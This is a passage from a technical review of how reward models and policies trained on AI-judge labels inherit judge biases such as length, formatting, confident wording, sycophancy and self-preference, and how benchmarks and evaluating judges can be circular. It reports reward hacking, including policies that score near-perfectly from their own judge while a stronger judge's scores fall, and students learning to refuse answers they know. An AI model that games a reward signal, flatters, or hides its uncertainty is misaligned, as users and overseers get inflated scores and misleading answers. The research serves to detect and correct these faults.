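| Verdicts only | 70.3% | 55.9% |
| With score differences | 72.7% | 57.3% |
| With minimal rewrites as well | 76.8% | 58.8% |
| With text prediction as well | 79.5% | 61.1% |
| GPT-4o itself | 82.4% | 67.6% |

The additions closed about three quarters of the reward model's gap to GPT-4o on RewardBench and nearly half on RM-Bench. The reward model beat GPT-4o on RewardBench, by one point at 83.6%, only when Zhou and colleagues started from pairs that already had reliable labels and dropped those where GPT-4o disagreed with the label. Dropping those pairs removes many of GPT-4o's mistakes before training, so the lead isn't evidence that training averaged them out.

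The reward model scored 57.9% on IFBench, a test of following detailed instructions, while its judge, GPT-4o, scored 50.8%. A reward model trained only on the judge's verdicts scored 50.2%, about the same as the judge, so the gain came from the extra information.

RM-Bench also shows how a reward model can exaggerate its judge's weakness. On the benchmark's hard pairs, the worse answer has the more appealing style. GPT-4o was right on 48.2% of them, while the reward model trained only on its verdicts was right on 13.6%. On easy pairs, where style favors the better answer, the reward model beat GPT-4o by 91.9% to 83.8%. The averaging argument predicts this pattern for a judge that is right slightly less than half the time on one kind of pair. But the reward model may have learned to rely on style for a reason other than GPT-4o's errors. If well-styled responses were usually better in the training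 data, even perfect labels would have taught it to do so.

The verdict-only model's performance depended heavily on the amount of data. With 1,000 prompts instead of 10,000, it scored 50.3% on RewardBench, no better than guessing, while the full method still reached 76.1%. A small set of verdicts may contain useful information that a reward model can't separate from the noise without more data.

### Responses from newer models

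A reward model that beats its judge on responses from current models may not do so on responses from newer ones. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this shift in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They used judges rather than reward models, but these judges also learned from a fixed set of pairs. They trained three language models in three ways to choose between a right and a wrong answer to olympiad-style math problems. The training answers came from older, weaker models such as Gemma 2 9B, and the test answers came from newer, stronger ones such as Llama 3.3 70B.

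All nine trained judges were less accurate on newer models' answers than on older models', by 0.9 to 6.2 points. This seems to be mainly because they had trained on older answers, not because newer answers are harder to judge. When Singh and colleagues trained the judges on newer answers instead, accuracy on newer answers improved in every case, by up to 7.6 points, and eight of the nine retrained judges were then less accurate on older answers than on newer ones.

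Most of the judges also did worse on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training data, in one case by 10.2 points. The labels were based on known answers, so bad labels can't explain these losses. Better AI labels alone therefore wouldn't keep a reward model accurate as the questions change.

Retraining from scratch may not be necessary. When the researchers continued training three older judges on newer answers, two became about as accurate on those answers as judges trained on them from the start. The third was still 3.3 points less accurate. A developer with a prompted judge can instead switch to a newer language model, so a reward model that isn't updated may lose its lead over a prompted judge.

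### What "better than the judge" means on different tests

Skywork's reward model was less accurate than its judges on both benchmarks that use questions with checkable answers. No reward model described here, without outside help, is clearly more accurate than a strong judge on such questions.

On human-labeled pairs, a better reward model is one that predicts people's choices more often, which it can do by learning the tastes of one group. The Skywork researchers trained a separate reward model on each of dozens of public datasets. The one trained on 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena had the highest accuracy, 69.4%, on PPE Preference, which consists of votes from the same site, but its average across all seven benchmarks was among the lowest.

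Mistakes in human labels also make any real improvement over the judge look smaller. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time and its reward model 90%, but the test labels are right only 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated to those of the judge or the reward model. The measured accuracies would be 65% and 74%, so a 15-point lead would look like a 9-point lead.

Benchmark averages and human judgments can rank the same two scorers differently. Skywork's 1.7-billion-parameter reward model averaged 75.2 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 70.4 for GPT-4o, one of its judges. On the company's human-labeled test, GPT-4o agreed with people 74.3% of the time, compared with 71.0% for the reward model.

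If the same judge labeled the test, the reward model can't beat it, because the judge's own verdicts count as correct. Such a test can also give a worse reward model a higher score. In the idealized example, the reward model that orders every pair correctly would match only 75% of its judge's held-out labels, because random errors can't be predicted, while the reward model that learned purely systematic errors would match 100% of its judge's. The program-written labels that Huang and colleagues tested fit this pattern. They did worse than GPT-4's labels on tests that GPT-4 had labeled but better on RewardBench, especially on reasoning and safety.

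The most useful comparison is to test the judge and the reward model on the same pairs, using labels that neither produced, and to report accuracy separately for each kind of pair. This separation matters because a reward model could have higher average accuracy than its judge and still be wrong every time the worse answer is better written.

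## Which judge biases the reward model inherits

Unlike position bias, a judge's preference for length, formatting or confident wording can pass to a reward model, because the model can detect these features in the responses.

### How a small bias grows

Suppose a judge compares equally good responses, one long and one short, and picks the long one 65% of the time. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the reward model also predicts 65%, which gives the long response a bonus of

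$$\ln\frac{0.65}{0.35} \approx 0.62.$$

This bonus is large enough to cancel out a modest difference in quality. When quality is equal, even a small bonus decides every best-of-n comparison. If the policy writes long responses half the time, four draws will include at least one 94% of the time, and the reward model will pick a long one.

In reinforcement learning, the result depends on the penalty strength $\beta$. The policy that earns the highest penalized reward is

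$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

so training can multiply the odds of a long response by $e^{0.62/\beta}$.

| Use of the reward model | Share of long responses |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\beta = 1$ | 65% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\beta = 0.2$ | 96% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\beta = 0.1$ | 99.8% |
| Best of 4 | 94% |
| Best of 16 | Over 99.9% |

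With $\beta = 1$, the policy reproduces the judge's 65% preference, and smaller values of $\beta$ amplify it. Training may stop well before this optimum, so real policies can shift less. Differences in quality also weaken the effect. If the quality part of the score has a standard deviation of 1, best-of-16 picks a long response about 75% of the time.

Real reward models similarly exaggerate preferences in their training labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a popular training collection. When only one response in a pair used list-style formatting, the labels favored it 65.5% of the time. The paper then tested four reward models trained on the collection, along with three AI judges, on answers rewritten to differ mainly in structure. The models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time. The paper calls the training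 labels human, but the collection mixes human and AI labels. The results therefore show how a preference grows, but not whether humans or AI judges introduced it.

A reward model may learn a format bias from very few biased pairs. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every UltraFeedback pair that contained the format they were studying and trained a reward model on the rest. When two responses were identical except for a list, this model scored the one with the list higher 51% of the time. Adding list-favoring pairs equal to 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, raised the figure to 77.5%. The same share of bold-favoring pairs raised the figure for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. The effect was probably this large because the rest of the data contained no evidence about these formats.

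The researchers then used their reward models to train Llama 3 8B, which already tended to use bold text and lists. Every trained version used them more, including the one whose reward model was trained without any added pairs.

### Length

GPT-4 and people both tend to choose longer responses. In data that Zhang and colleagues collected from AlpacaEval, the responses GPT-4 preferred averaged 325 words and the others 239. For votes by Chatbot Arena users, the averages were 192 and 160. In UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled, they were 198 and 175, a smaller gap than in the human votes. These gaps are only rough signs of bias, because each dataset contains different responses and the longer ones may be better.

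LLMBar's adversarial pairs, in which the worse answer looks better, give stronger evidence about judges. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that 72% of their 50 judges did worse than guessing on these pairs, although the judges' median accuracy on easy pairs was 89%. They also edited activations while the judges ran, which let them locate internal pathways that carry length bias and switch them off.

Some newer reward models are biased against long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school math problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a correct answer padded to about 477 words. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was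 padded, sometimes preferring the short wrong answer. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

### Formatting

To measure format bias, Zhang and colleagues took 200 responses for each format that used it, and removed only the format. A judge or reward model that ignored formatting would prefer the original about half the time.

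| Format added | GPT-4 Turbo | Zephyr | ArmoRM | FsfairX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 89.5% | 37.5% | 98% | 95.5% |
| Lists | 75.8% | 50% | 50.5% | 68.5% |
| Emojis | 86.8% | 26.5% | 55% | 15% |
| Exclamation marks | 80.5% | 72% | 34.5% | 28.5% |
| Links | 87.3% | 58% | 27% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 88.8% | 21% | 28.5% | 59.5% |

Zephyr is the most revealing case because its preference training used only UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels. It is a policy, but the researchers used the change in each response's probability as a reward. GPT-4 Turbo favored all six formats, while Zephyr favored only exclamation marks and links, so a trained model doesn't always inherit its judge's biases.

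Zhang and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback's four aspect scores directed GPT-4's attention away from formatting. The response pairs may matter too, since a judge's preference for emojis can affect few labels if few responses in the dataset contain them. Scoring by aspect doesn't reliably remove format bias. ArmoRM also scores separate aspects, and it is close to neutral on lists and emojis, but it prefers bold text almost every time.

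### Substance against style on RM-Bench

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built a test that separates a response's content from its style. For about 1,300 prompts on chat, math, code and safety, they produced a good response and a bad one, and wrote each in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. For chat, GPT-4o inserted factual errors into good answers, and people checked the results. For math and code, the researchers sampled GPT-4o until they had both a right and a wrong answer.

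The three styles produce nine comparisons per prompt. The good response is more elaborate than the bad one in the easy comparisons, matches its style in the normal ones, and is less elaborate in the hard ones.

In an example about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence and 4.47 to a copy that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". A longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66. Its lead of 0.18 over the correct sentence implies only a 54% preference, but best-of-n would choose it over the correct one every time.

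| Reward model | Year | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 2024 | 88.6% | 67.1% | 34.9% |
| Skywork, 8B, first generation | 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron, 340B | 2024 | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| Skywork, 1.7B, second generation | 2025 | 93.0% | 83.4% | 59.7% |
| Skywork, 8B, second generation | 2025 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork, 8B, experimental version | 2025 | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

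The two main 8-billion-parameter Skywork models start from Llama 3.1, so better training data probably explains most of the 40-point gain on hard pairs. Many reward models still in use are far weaker. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured scores on hard pairs between 44.6% and 60.0% for five of them. But scores from different papers aren't strictly comparable, since RM-Mistral-7B got 34.9% in the original study and 44.6% in this one.

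A reward model can also score high on hard pairs because it penalizes elaborate style. SOLAR-10.7B, a chatbot that Liu, Yao and colleagues used as a reward model, scored 69.4% on hard pairs but only 57.5% on easy ones. Developers should therefore look for high scores on both.

RM-Bench scores seem to predict how much a policy will depend on style. Among four policies trained with different reward models, those whose reward models had higher hard scores on chat depended less on style. But four policies are a small sample, and the correlation between RM-Bench scores and performance on other tasks was a moderate 0.55, which could be due to chance.

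### Human labels can produce more style bias

Liu, Yao and colleagues also tested 13-billion-parameter reward models from one model family, each trained on a different preference dataset. Their chat results show that human labels don't prevent style bias.

| Training data | Labels | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues | Human | 61.2% | 59.7% | 52.8% |
| Stack Exchange | Human | 89.1% | 67.2% | 20.2% |
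| Chatbot Arena | Human | 87.6% | 54.3% | 12.6% |
| Nectar | GPT-4 | 74.5% | 48.1% | 15.9% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 61.8% | 45.4% | 23.5% |

The gap between easy and hard pairs is largest for Chatbot Arena, at 75 points, and smallest for the Anthropic dialogues, at 8, both of which were labeled by people. The datasets labeled by GPT-4 fall in between, at 59 points for Nectar and 38 for UltraFeedback. The datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so the differences can't be attributed to the labelers alone. The models trained on GPT-4's labels did slightly worse than guessing when styles matched, so their gaps may be smaller than Chatbot Arena's partly because they had learned so little.

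Style bias can also reverse between subjects. On math, the Nectar model scored 63.6% on hard pairs and 32.1% on easy ones, so it seems to have favored the plainer response. Much of both biases would be hard to see in an average over all subjects.

Reward models can exaggerate even a style preference that people share. *BiasReducer* includes a test made from Chatbot Arena votes in which style conflicts with what people preferred. RM-Mistral-7B chose the human favorite only 20.3% of the time. The test overstates the problem because it leaves out votes where style and human preference agree, but it does show how little weight other qualities had when they conflicted with style.

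### Confidence and sycophancy

Confident wording misleads people as well as models. In Hosking and colleagues' study, described earlier, crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, which actually had the most. Labels like theirs would teach a reward model to favor confident wording.

Fein and colleagues measured this preference by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. All five reward models scored a direct wrong answer higher than the same answer with the hedge. Hedging the correct answer instead lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. A policy trained with these reward models would tend to earn more reward for leaving out its uncertainty.

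Sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, seems to be stronger in AI judges than in people. Bharadwaj and colleagues had AI judges and people compare neutral answers with flattering rewrites. The AI judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, and people about half the time. Each test used only 100 pairs, but the gap is too large to be noise.

The researchers' reward models chose flattery about as often as people did. They differed more from people on jargon and vague claims, where they disagreed with the human majority on over half the pairs. In the training sample, responses with jargon beat responses without it only 54.4% of the time.

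Telling a judge to avoid sycophancy may not stop the reward model from favoring it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) had a Gemma model label preference pairs using Claude's constitution, which discourages sycophancy, then fitted a reward made of separate, readable criteria to those labels. Sycophancy still received a positive weight, as it did with all three models tested.

Fein and colleagues found sycophancy in reward models even on questions the models otherwise got right. They tested each model on only those questions, adding a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models favored agreeing with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. A recent 8-billion-parameter Skywork model had the lowest rate and the older DeBERTa model had the highest, but another recent model reached 58%.

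### Self-preference

AI judges may favor their own writing. In Zheng and colleagues' early comparison, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 didn't favor its own answers. The data were too limited to rule out other explanations.

A reward model's input doesn't identify who wrote a response, so the model can inherit self-preference only as a preference for the judge's style. This is hard to detect in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 was the judge. Its own answers were often the best in the pool, so even an unbiased judge's labels would train a reward model to associate GPT-4's style with quality.

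To test whether a reward model favors the styles of particular language models, Fein and colleagues measured how much more probability one language model assigned to a response than other language models did. They compared this with the reward model's score for 4,800 responses. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but some reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular language models. At 0.4, a model's style would account for about 16% of the variation in the reward model's ranking of the responses.

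These biases may also come from the base model's pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma had different value biases even when the researchers controlled for the source and amount of preference data. A developer who finds a bias in a reward model therefore can't assume that the judge caused it.

### Errors the judge can't see

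A judge may miss an error because it lacks the information to find it. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave AI judges the same outputs with and without the material those outputs had to be consistent with, such as a source article.

In one example, a user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages, then answered that they didn't contain the cost. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When the researchers also showed it the passages, it pointed to one that gave a price per square foot.

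Giving judges the source text improved their accuracy more than switching judges did. On a benchmark of factual claims, three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more had balanced accuracies of 56.5–58.7% without the source and 77.5–79.5% with it, where guessing scores 50%. With only the most relevant 11% of a source, the judges could still find 98% of the errors they could find with the full text.

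Adding a reference answer helped on questions with a single answer, but on news summaries it removed 82% of the improvement in precision that the source article had provided. A reference summary is one of many acceptable summaries, so the judge may have treated harmless differences from it as errors.

A judge that labels preference pairs without seeing the source can't penalize an answer for contradicting it, so it may favor the more fluent or confident answer. Showing the judge the source would improve the labels. But a reward model that sees only the question and the answer still can't check for contradictions with the source when it scores a new response.

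### What reinforcement learning inherits from a grader

The most detailed evidence about inherited faults comes from Yue and Vance, whose experiment with "I don't know" answers came up earlier. They trained two student models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, in 814 runs on three trivia datasets.

The graders had different information. Some runs used an answer key, some used the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, and some used a judge given the correct answer. Others used one of five open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters, given only the question and the student's answer. In another version, the student graded its own answers, accepting one if at least 20 of 32 samples from before training agreed on it.

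The small judges also varied in strictness. At its default setting, the Qwen3.5 9B judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained students' answers, so its students had little reason to admit ignorance. The researchers therefore made judges stricter until they accepted only 50% or 35% of answers.

The table shows results for one dataset, PopQA. True reward is the reward a student would get from a grader with the correct answers, where "I don't know" scores 50 and a right answer scores 100. The last two columns show how many capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, the student named correctly before training but refused to name afterward.

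| Grader | True reward, Qwen | True reward, Llama | Capitals refused, Qwen | Capitals refused, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 65.3 | 80.7 | – | – |
| Answer key | 71.4 | 83.7 | 0% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.8 | 84.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Judge that saw the correct answer | 72.6 | 85.9 | 0% | 0% |
| Student's own samples | 71.2 | 82.9 | 9% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, default | 65.5 | 81.7 | 0% | 0% |
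| Qwen3.5 9B, accepts 50% | 70.4 | 74.3 | 15% | 88% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, accepts 35% | 66.9 | 69.0 | 82% | 98% |

Training with the strictest judge made Llama worse than it had been before. The judge had rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about former states, and Llama generalized from these rejections. Across four judges at this strictness, Llama rejected 62–95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge approved.

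The students still knew these capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama named 95% of the refused capitals correctly. The problem also didn't show up in the usual measures, because students of strict judges refused about as many known answers overall as students whose grader rejected right answers at random. The refusals of the strict judges' students were concentrated in particular subjects.

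To compare how well different faults carried over, the researchers divided each fault's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions.

| Fault in the grader | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepting an arbitrary set of wrong answers | 1% |
| Accepting wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Accepting wrong answers that every judge accepts | 26% |
| Rejecting right answers, as a strict judge does | 17–27% |
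| Accepting long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejecting right answers to certain kinds of question | 77–87% |

Faults carried over best when the student could recognize them from the question or the form of the answer. This fits the results for reward models, where length and formatting have large effects, but the comparison is only an analogy.

Answer keys can have such blind spots too. On another dataset, NQ-open, grading against the answer key marked 37–39% of correct answers wrong because their wording didn't match. Llama was slightly worse after training than before, and four of six Qwen runs learned to answer every question with "I don't know".

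### Safety labels on unfamiliar inputs

Schwinn and colleagues found that judges of harmful content can perform close to chance on the unusual inputs that safety testers produce, according to *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026). High accuracy on ordinary conversations is therefore weak evidence that a judge's labels are right on unfamiliar ones.

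Missing labels can also follow a pattern. Lyu and Rahmani had a language model classify 200 prompts, and it failed to produce a usable result for eight, all in the same sensitive category. A developer who dropped such failures would leave the reward model with less training on the kinds of prompts its judge failed to label.

### Which biases are easier to correct

AI judges and people both prefer longer responses, bold text, lists and an affirmative tone, though GPT-4's preferences are usually stronger. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 also favors emojis and links, while people don't. Replacing an AI judge with human annotators would therefore reduce the reward model's bias toward emojis, and perhaps toward flattery, but not necessarily toward length or confidence.

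How easily developers can correct a bias depends more on how the reward model represents it than on who introduced it. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's activations separately for long and short answers, and treated the difference as a "length direction". They then removed that direction before the model computed its score. In the DeBERTa model, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, averaged over the five models, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

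The same method made the reward models penalize expressions of doubt less, but its strength had to be chosen carefully. Applied fully to stated confidence levels, it raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. It didn't work well for sycophancy, because the reward models also favored agreement less when the user was right. Model-specific style seems similarly hard to separate from quality.

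Formatting bias is easier to correct. *SteerRM* (2026) suppressed format-related features inside six reward models and raised their hard scores on RM-Bench by 3.4 to 10.3 points, with little loss on normal pairs. *BiasReducer* adjusts only the final layer and chooses which attributes to correct for each new dataset without preference labels for it. It raised the average hard score of five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8%, while the better of two retraining methods reached 56.8%.

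Some corrections replace one bias with another. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that existing methods consistently gained accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs but lost it on the easy ones. Changing the training data has limits too. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the wordy, vague or flattering version was rejected, disagreement with the human majority fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

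## When AI judges score models trained on AI labels

GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback's preference pairs, the reward model UltraRM was trained on those labels, and a policy was trained on UltraRM's scores. GPT-4 then judged the policy's responses. A better score could mean that the responses improved, or that they moved closer to GPT-4's preferences, which people may not share. The same ambiguity can arise with a related judge, such as a newer model from the same developer, if it shares GPT-4's preferences.

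### Circular benchmarks and circular policy tests

Developers can run into this problem when they test a reward model and again when they test the finished policy.

A reward model benchmark uses a fixed set of responses. If the same judge labeled both the training data and the benchmark, a reward model earns points by repeating the judge's mistakes. But nobody chose the responses to exploit those mistakes, so the mistakes are about as common in the benchmark as in any other data the judge labels.

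Tests of a trained policy are more vulnerable, because best-of-n and reinforcement learning favor responses that the reward model overrates. If the evaluating judge overrates the same responses, its mistakes can be far more common in the test than in the training data.

Suppose responses vary independently in quality and in some feature of style, each with a standard deviation of 1. People care only about quality. The judge adds the two, and the reward model copies the judge perfectly. Best-of-16 then picks responses that score, on average, 2.50 points above the average response on the judge's scale, with half of that gain from quality and half from style.

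| Scorer | Weight on style | Measured improvement |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 1.25 |
| Judge with no preference for the style | 0 | 1.25 |
| Judge with half the preference | 0.5 | 1.87 |
| Judge that labeled the data | 1 | 2.50 |

The labeling judge's scores show twice the real improvement. A second judge helps only to the extent that it doesn't share the first judge's preference for the style.

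### Where reward model benchmarks get their labels

Benchmarks can avoid circular labels by using human votes or checkable answers. PPE, a benchmark by Frick and colleagues, uses both and has no AI-judged labels. Its preference part consists of votes from 6,120 Chatbot Arena users. Its correctness part takes 2,555 prompts from tests with known answers or automatic checks, and includes 32 responses to each. JudgeBench also relies on known answers.

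*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 49 kinds of real-world use and tests best-of-n selection as well as pairs. It is more exposed to bias from AI labels because its own labels started as GPT-4 ratings, which people then checked. A reward model trained on GPT-4's labels could therefore have an advantage on this benchmark.

RewardBench and its successor mix several sources. The original takes many pairs from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, with labels that its developers verified by hand. It also includes pairs of working and buggy programs, as well as requests that a model should or shouldn't refuse. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a different method for each of its parts.

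| Part of RewardBench 2 | Prompts | How the researchers separated good and bad responses |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | Had a model answer altered prompts to produce off-topic responses |
| Factuality | 475 | Required two language models to agree, with human spot checks |
| Safety | 450 | Had GPT-4o apply written rules, then checked every example |
| Math | 183 | Took a majority vote over answers, then checked every example |
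| Precise instructions | 160 | Ran programs that test the instruction, then checked every example |
| Ties | 102 | Wrote and checked the examples by hand, with AI help |

Only the factuality part depends mainly on AI verdicts. It contains a quarter of the prompts but counts for a sixth of the final score, because the score is the unweighted average of the six parts.

### How the benchmarks correlate

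Benchmarks with human labels and benchmarks with AI-made labels can rank reward models similarly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* lists scores for eight earlier open reward models, which readers can use to calculate how closely each benchmark agrees with RewardBench.

| Benchmark | Source of labels | Correlation with RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | Human votes | 0.91 |
| RMB | GPT-4, checked by people | 0.89 |
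| RewardBench 2 | Mixed | 0.84 |
| JudgeBench | Known answers | 0.63 |
| PPE Correctness | Known answers | 0.24 |

The correlations are rough because they come from only eight models, several of them closely related. Still, RMB's scores also correlate at 0.83 with PPE's human votes, so RMB's GPT-4 ratings don't seem to have distorted the ranking much. The two parts of PPE correlate at only 0.15 with each other, although neither uses an AI judge, so what a benchmark tests seems to matter more here than who labeled it.

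In Skywork's larger comparison of 31 open reward models, RewardBench scores were a poor predictor of other scores among the highest-scoring models. As models improved from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench, their scores on other tests sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Sixteen of the top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data, so developers may have been repeating one approach that happened to suit RewardBench.

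A benchmark is meant to predict how well a reward model will work in use. In Frick and colleagues' test of nine reward models, described earlier, PPE scores correlated with users' ratings of the trained policies at 0.77, while RewardBench scores correlated negatively. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RewardBench, because they picked reward models that already did well on it. That left little variation in its scores, which weakens any correlation.

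Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models of widely varying quality. Each model picked one of 16 responses to each prompt in seven test sets. The models' average results on these test sets had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. An AI judge's preferences are very unlikely to explain this correlation, because six of the seven test sets have checkable answers.

The same benchmark was much less informative for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, and those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 generally produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy because their base model or training prompts differed from the policy's. A developer who picks the top reward model from a leaderboard may therefore get a worse policy, even if every label on the benchmark is correct.

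### GPT-4, Claude 3 and people judge the same policy

Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge a chatbot that GPT-4's own labels had helped to train. They trained the chatbot, the 13-billion-parameter UltraLM-13B, by reinforcement learning with the reward model UltraRM. By GPT-4's judgments, this training raised its average win rate on three test sets from 52.9% to 69.7%. Its opponent was Davinci003 on AlpacaEval and GPT-3.5 on Evol-Instruct and UltraChat. The latter two test sets come from the same collections as many of the training prompts.

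The evaluation was only partly circular, because UltraRM had also learned from human-labeled pairs. To see whether other judges agreed with GPT-4, Cui and colleagues compared win rates from GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and the majority vote of three annotators. They say the comparison covered the same 266 pairs.

| Judge | AlpacaEval | Evol-Instruct | UltraChat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% | 67.3% |
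| Claude 3 Sonnet | 95.1% | 59.6% | 73.5% | 76.1% |
| People | 78.5% | 68.1% | 46.3% | 64.3% |

On average, GPT-4 rated the policy only three points more favorably than people did, which Cui and colleagues took as a sign that the two are mostly consistent. But the average gap is small because larger differences on the individual datasets partly cancel out. The percentages fit 93 pairs from AlpacaEval, 91 from Evol-Instruct and 82 from UltraChat. If those counts are right, GPT-4 gave the policy five more wins than people did on AlpacaEval and twelve more on UltraChat, but ten fewer on Evol-Instruct.

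The differences would matter to a developer deciding what to improve next. The policy did slightly better on UltraChat than on Evol-Instruct when GPT-4 judged it, but much worse when people did, losing 34.1% of comparisons on UltraChat and 14.3% on Evol-Instruct.

Chance may explain part of this, since a win rate from 80 or 90 pairs has a margin of error of about 10 points. The Claude 3 figures are also doubtful because they don't correspond to whole numbers of wins on 93, 91 and 82 pairs. They may come from a different sample.

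If the Claude 3 figures are roughly right, they are evidence against the simple explanation that GPT-4 favored the policy because it had labeled the training data. Claude 3 hadn't labeled any of that data, yet it favored the policy even more. The two judges may share preferences that people don't have.

The experiment can't show how much training on GPT-4's labels inflated GPT-4's verdicts. To measure that, Cui and colleagues would also have needed human verdicts on the policy before training, or on a similar policy trained only on human labels. If GPT-4 overrated the policy as much before training as after, the reported improvement would be accurate even though the win rates were not.

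### Preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem and included the control that UltraFeedback's test lacked. Preference leakage occurs when a judge inflates a model's score because the judge is related to the language model that generated the training data. The judge and the generator may be the same model, one may have learned from the other, or they may belong to the same family.

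In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote responses to 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Li and colleagues trained a separate student model on each set, then had the generators judge the students against one another. If $W_{ij}$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives student $i$, and $A_i$ is the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, the leakage score is

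$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_j}{A_j}\right).$$

For two evenly matched students, a score of 20% means each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate while the other judge gives that student 40%.

The effect was large for some pairs of models, but judges didn't always score their own students higher. With Mistral 7B as the student, the effect was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. A larger student, Qwen 2.5 14B, showed the same pattern.

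Li and colleagues varied the relationship between judge and generator for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Relationship and training method | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model, student trained on its responses | 23.6% |
| Generator had learned from the judge, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Generator had learned from the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |
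| Same model, student trained on its preference labels | 5.2% |
| Same model, its responses used only as examples in the prompt | −2.7% |

Judges seem to favor their own students mainly because of style. When another model rewrote the responses to remove their characteristic style, leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had a similar effect. The judges did no better than guessing when asked to identify their own students' responses, but a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time. The judges therefore seem to favor a familiar style without recognizing its source.

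Most of these experiments concern generated text, but an AI judge that labels preference pairs usually doesn't write all the responses. The 5.2% result comes closest to that situation. Li and colleagues first trained the student on human-written data, then had each judge label pairs of responses and trained on those labels with direct preference optimization. Leakage was 7.7% on the Arena-Hard benchmark and 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, though chance alone could explain the AlpacaEval figure.

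In this one test, training on a judge's labels seems to pass on much less of the judge's preferences than training on its writing does. The effect of labels could be larger when a reward model trained on them is used in a long reinforcement learning run, because the policy has more opportunity to learn what the judge scores highly. UltraFeedback has both problems, since GPT-4 labeled the responses and wrote some of them.

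The leakage score shows that two judges disagree in favor of their own students, but it has no human reference, so it can't show which judge is closer to what people prefer. Li and colleagues compared a public ranking judged by GPT-4 with one based on human votes. Three Vicuna models, which they count as GPT-4's students, were 1.33 places higher on average in GPT-4's ranking, a small shift in a very small sample.

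### When the evaluating judges fail too

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) deliberately used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b both to label responses and to evaluate the resulting policies. They trained smaller judges on the labels, then trained the policies on those judges' scores.

Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, much as a reward model does. Policies trained with one of these judges earned nearly perfect scores from it, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. A developer who checked both scores would have seen that something was wrong.

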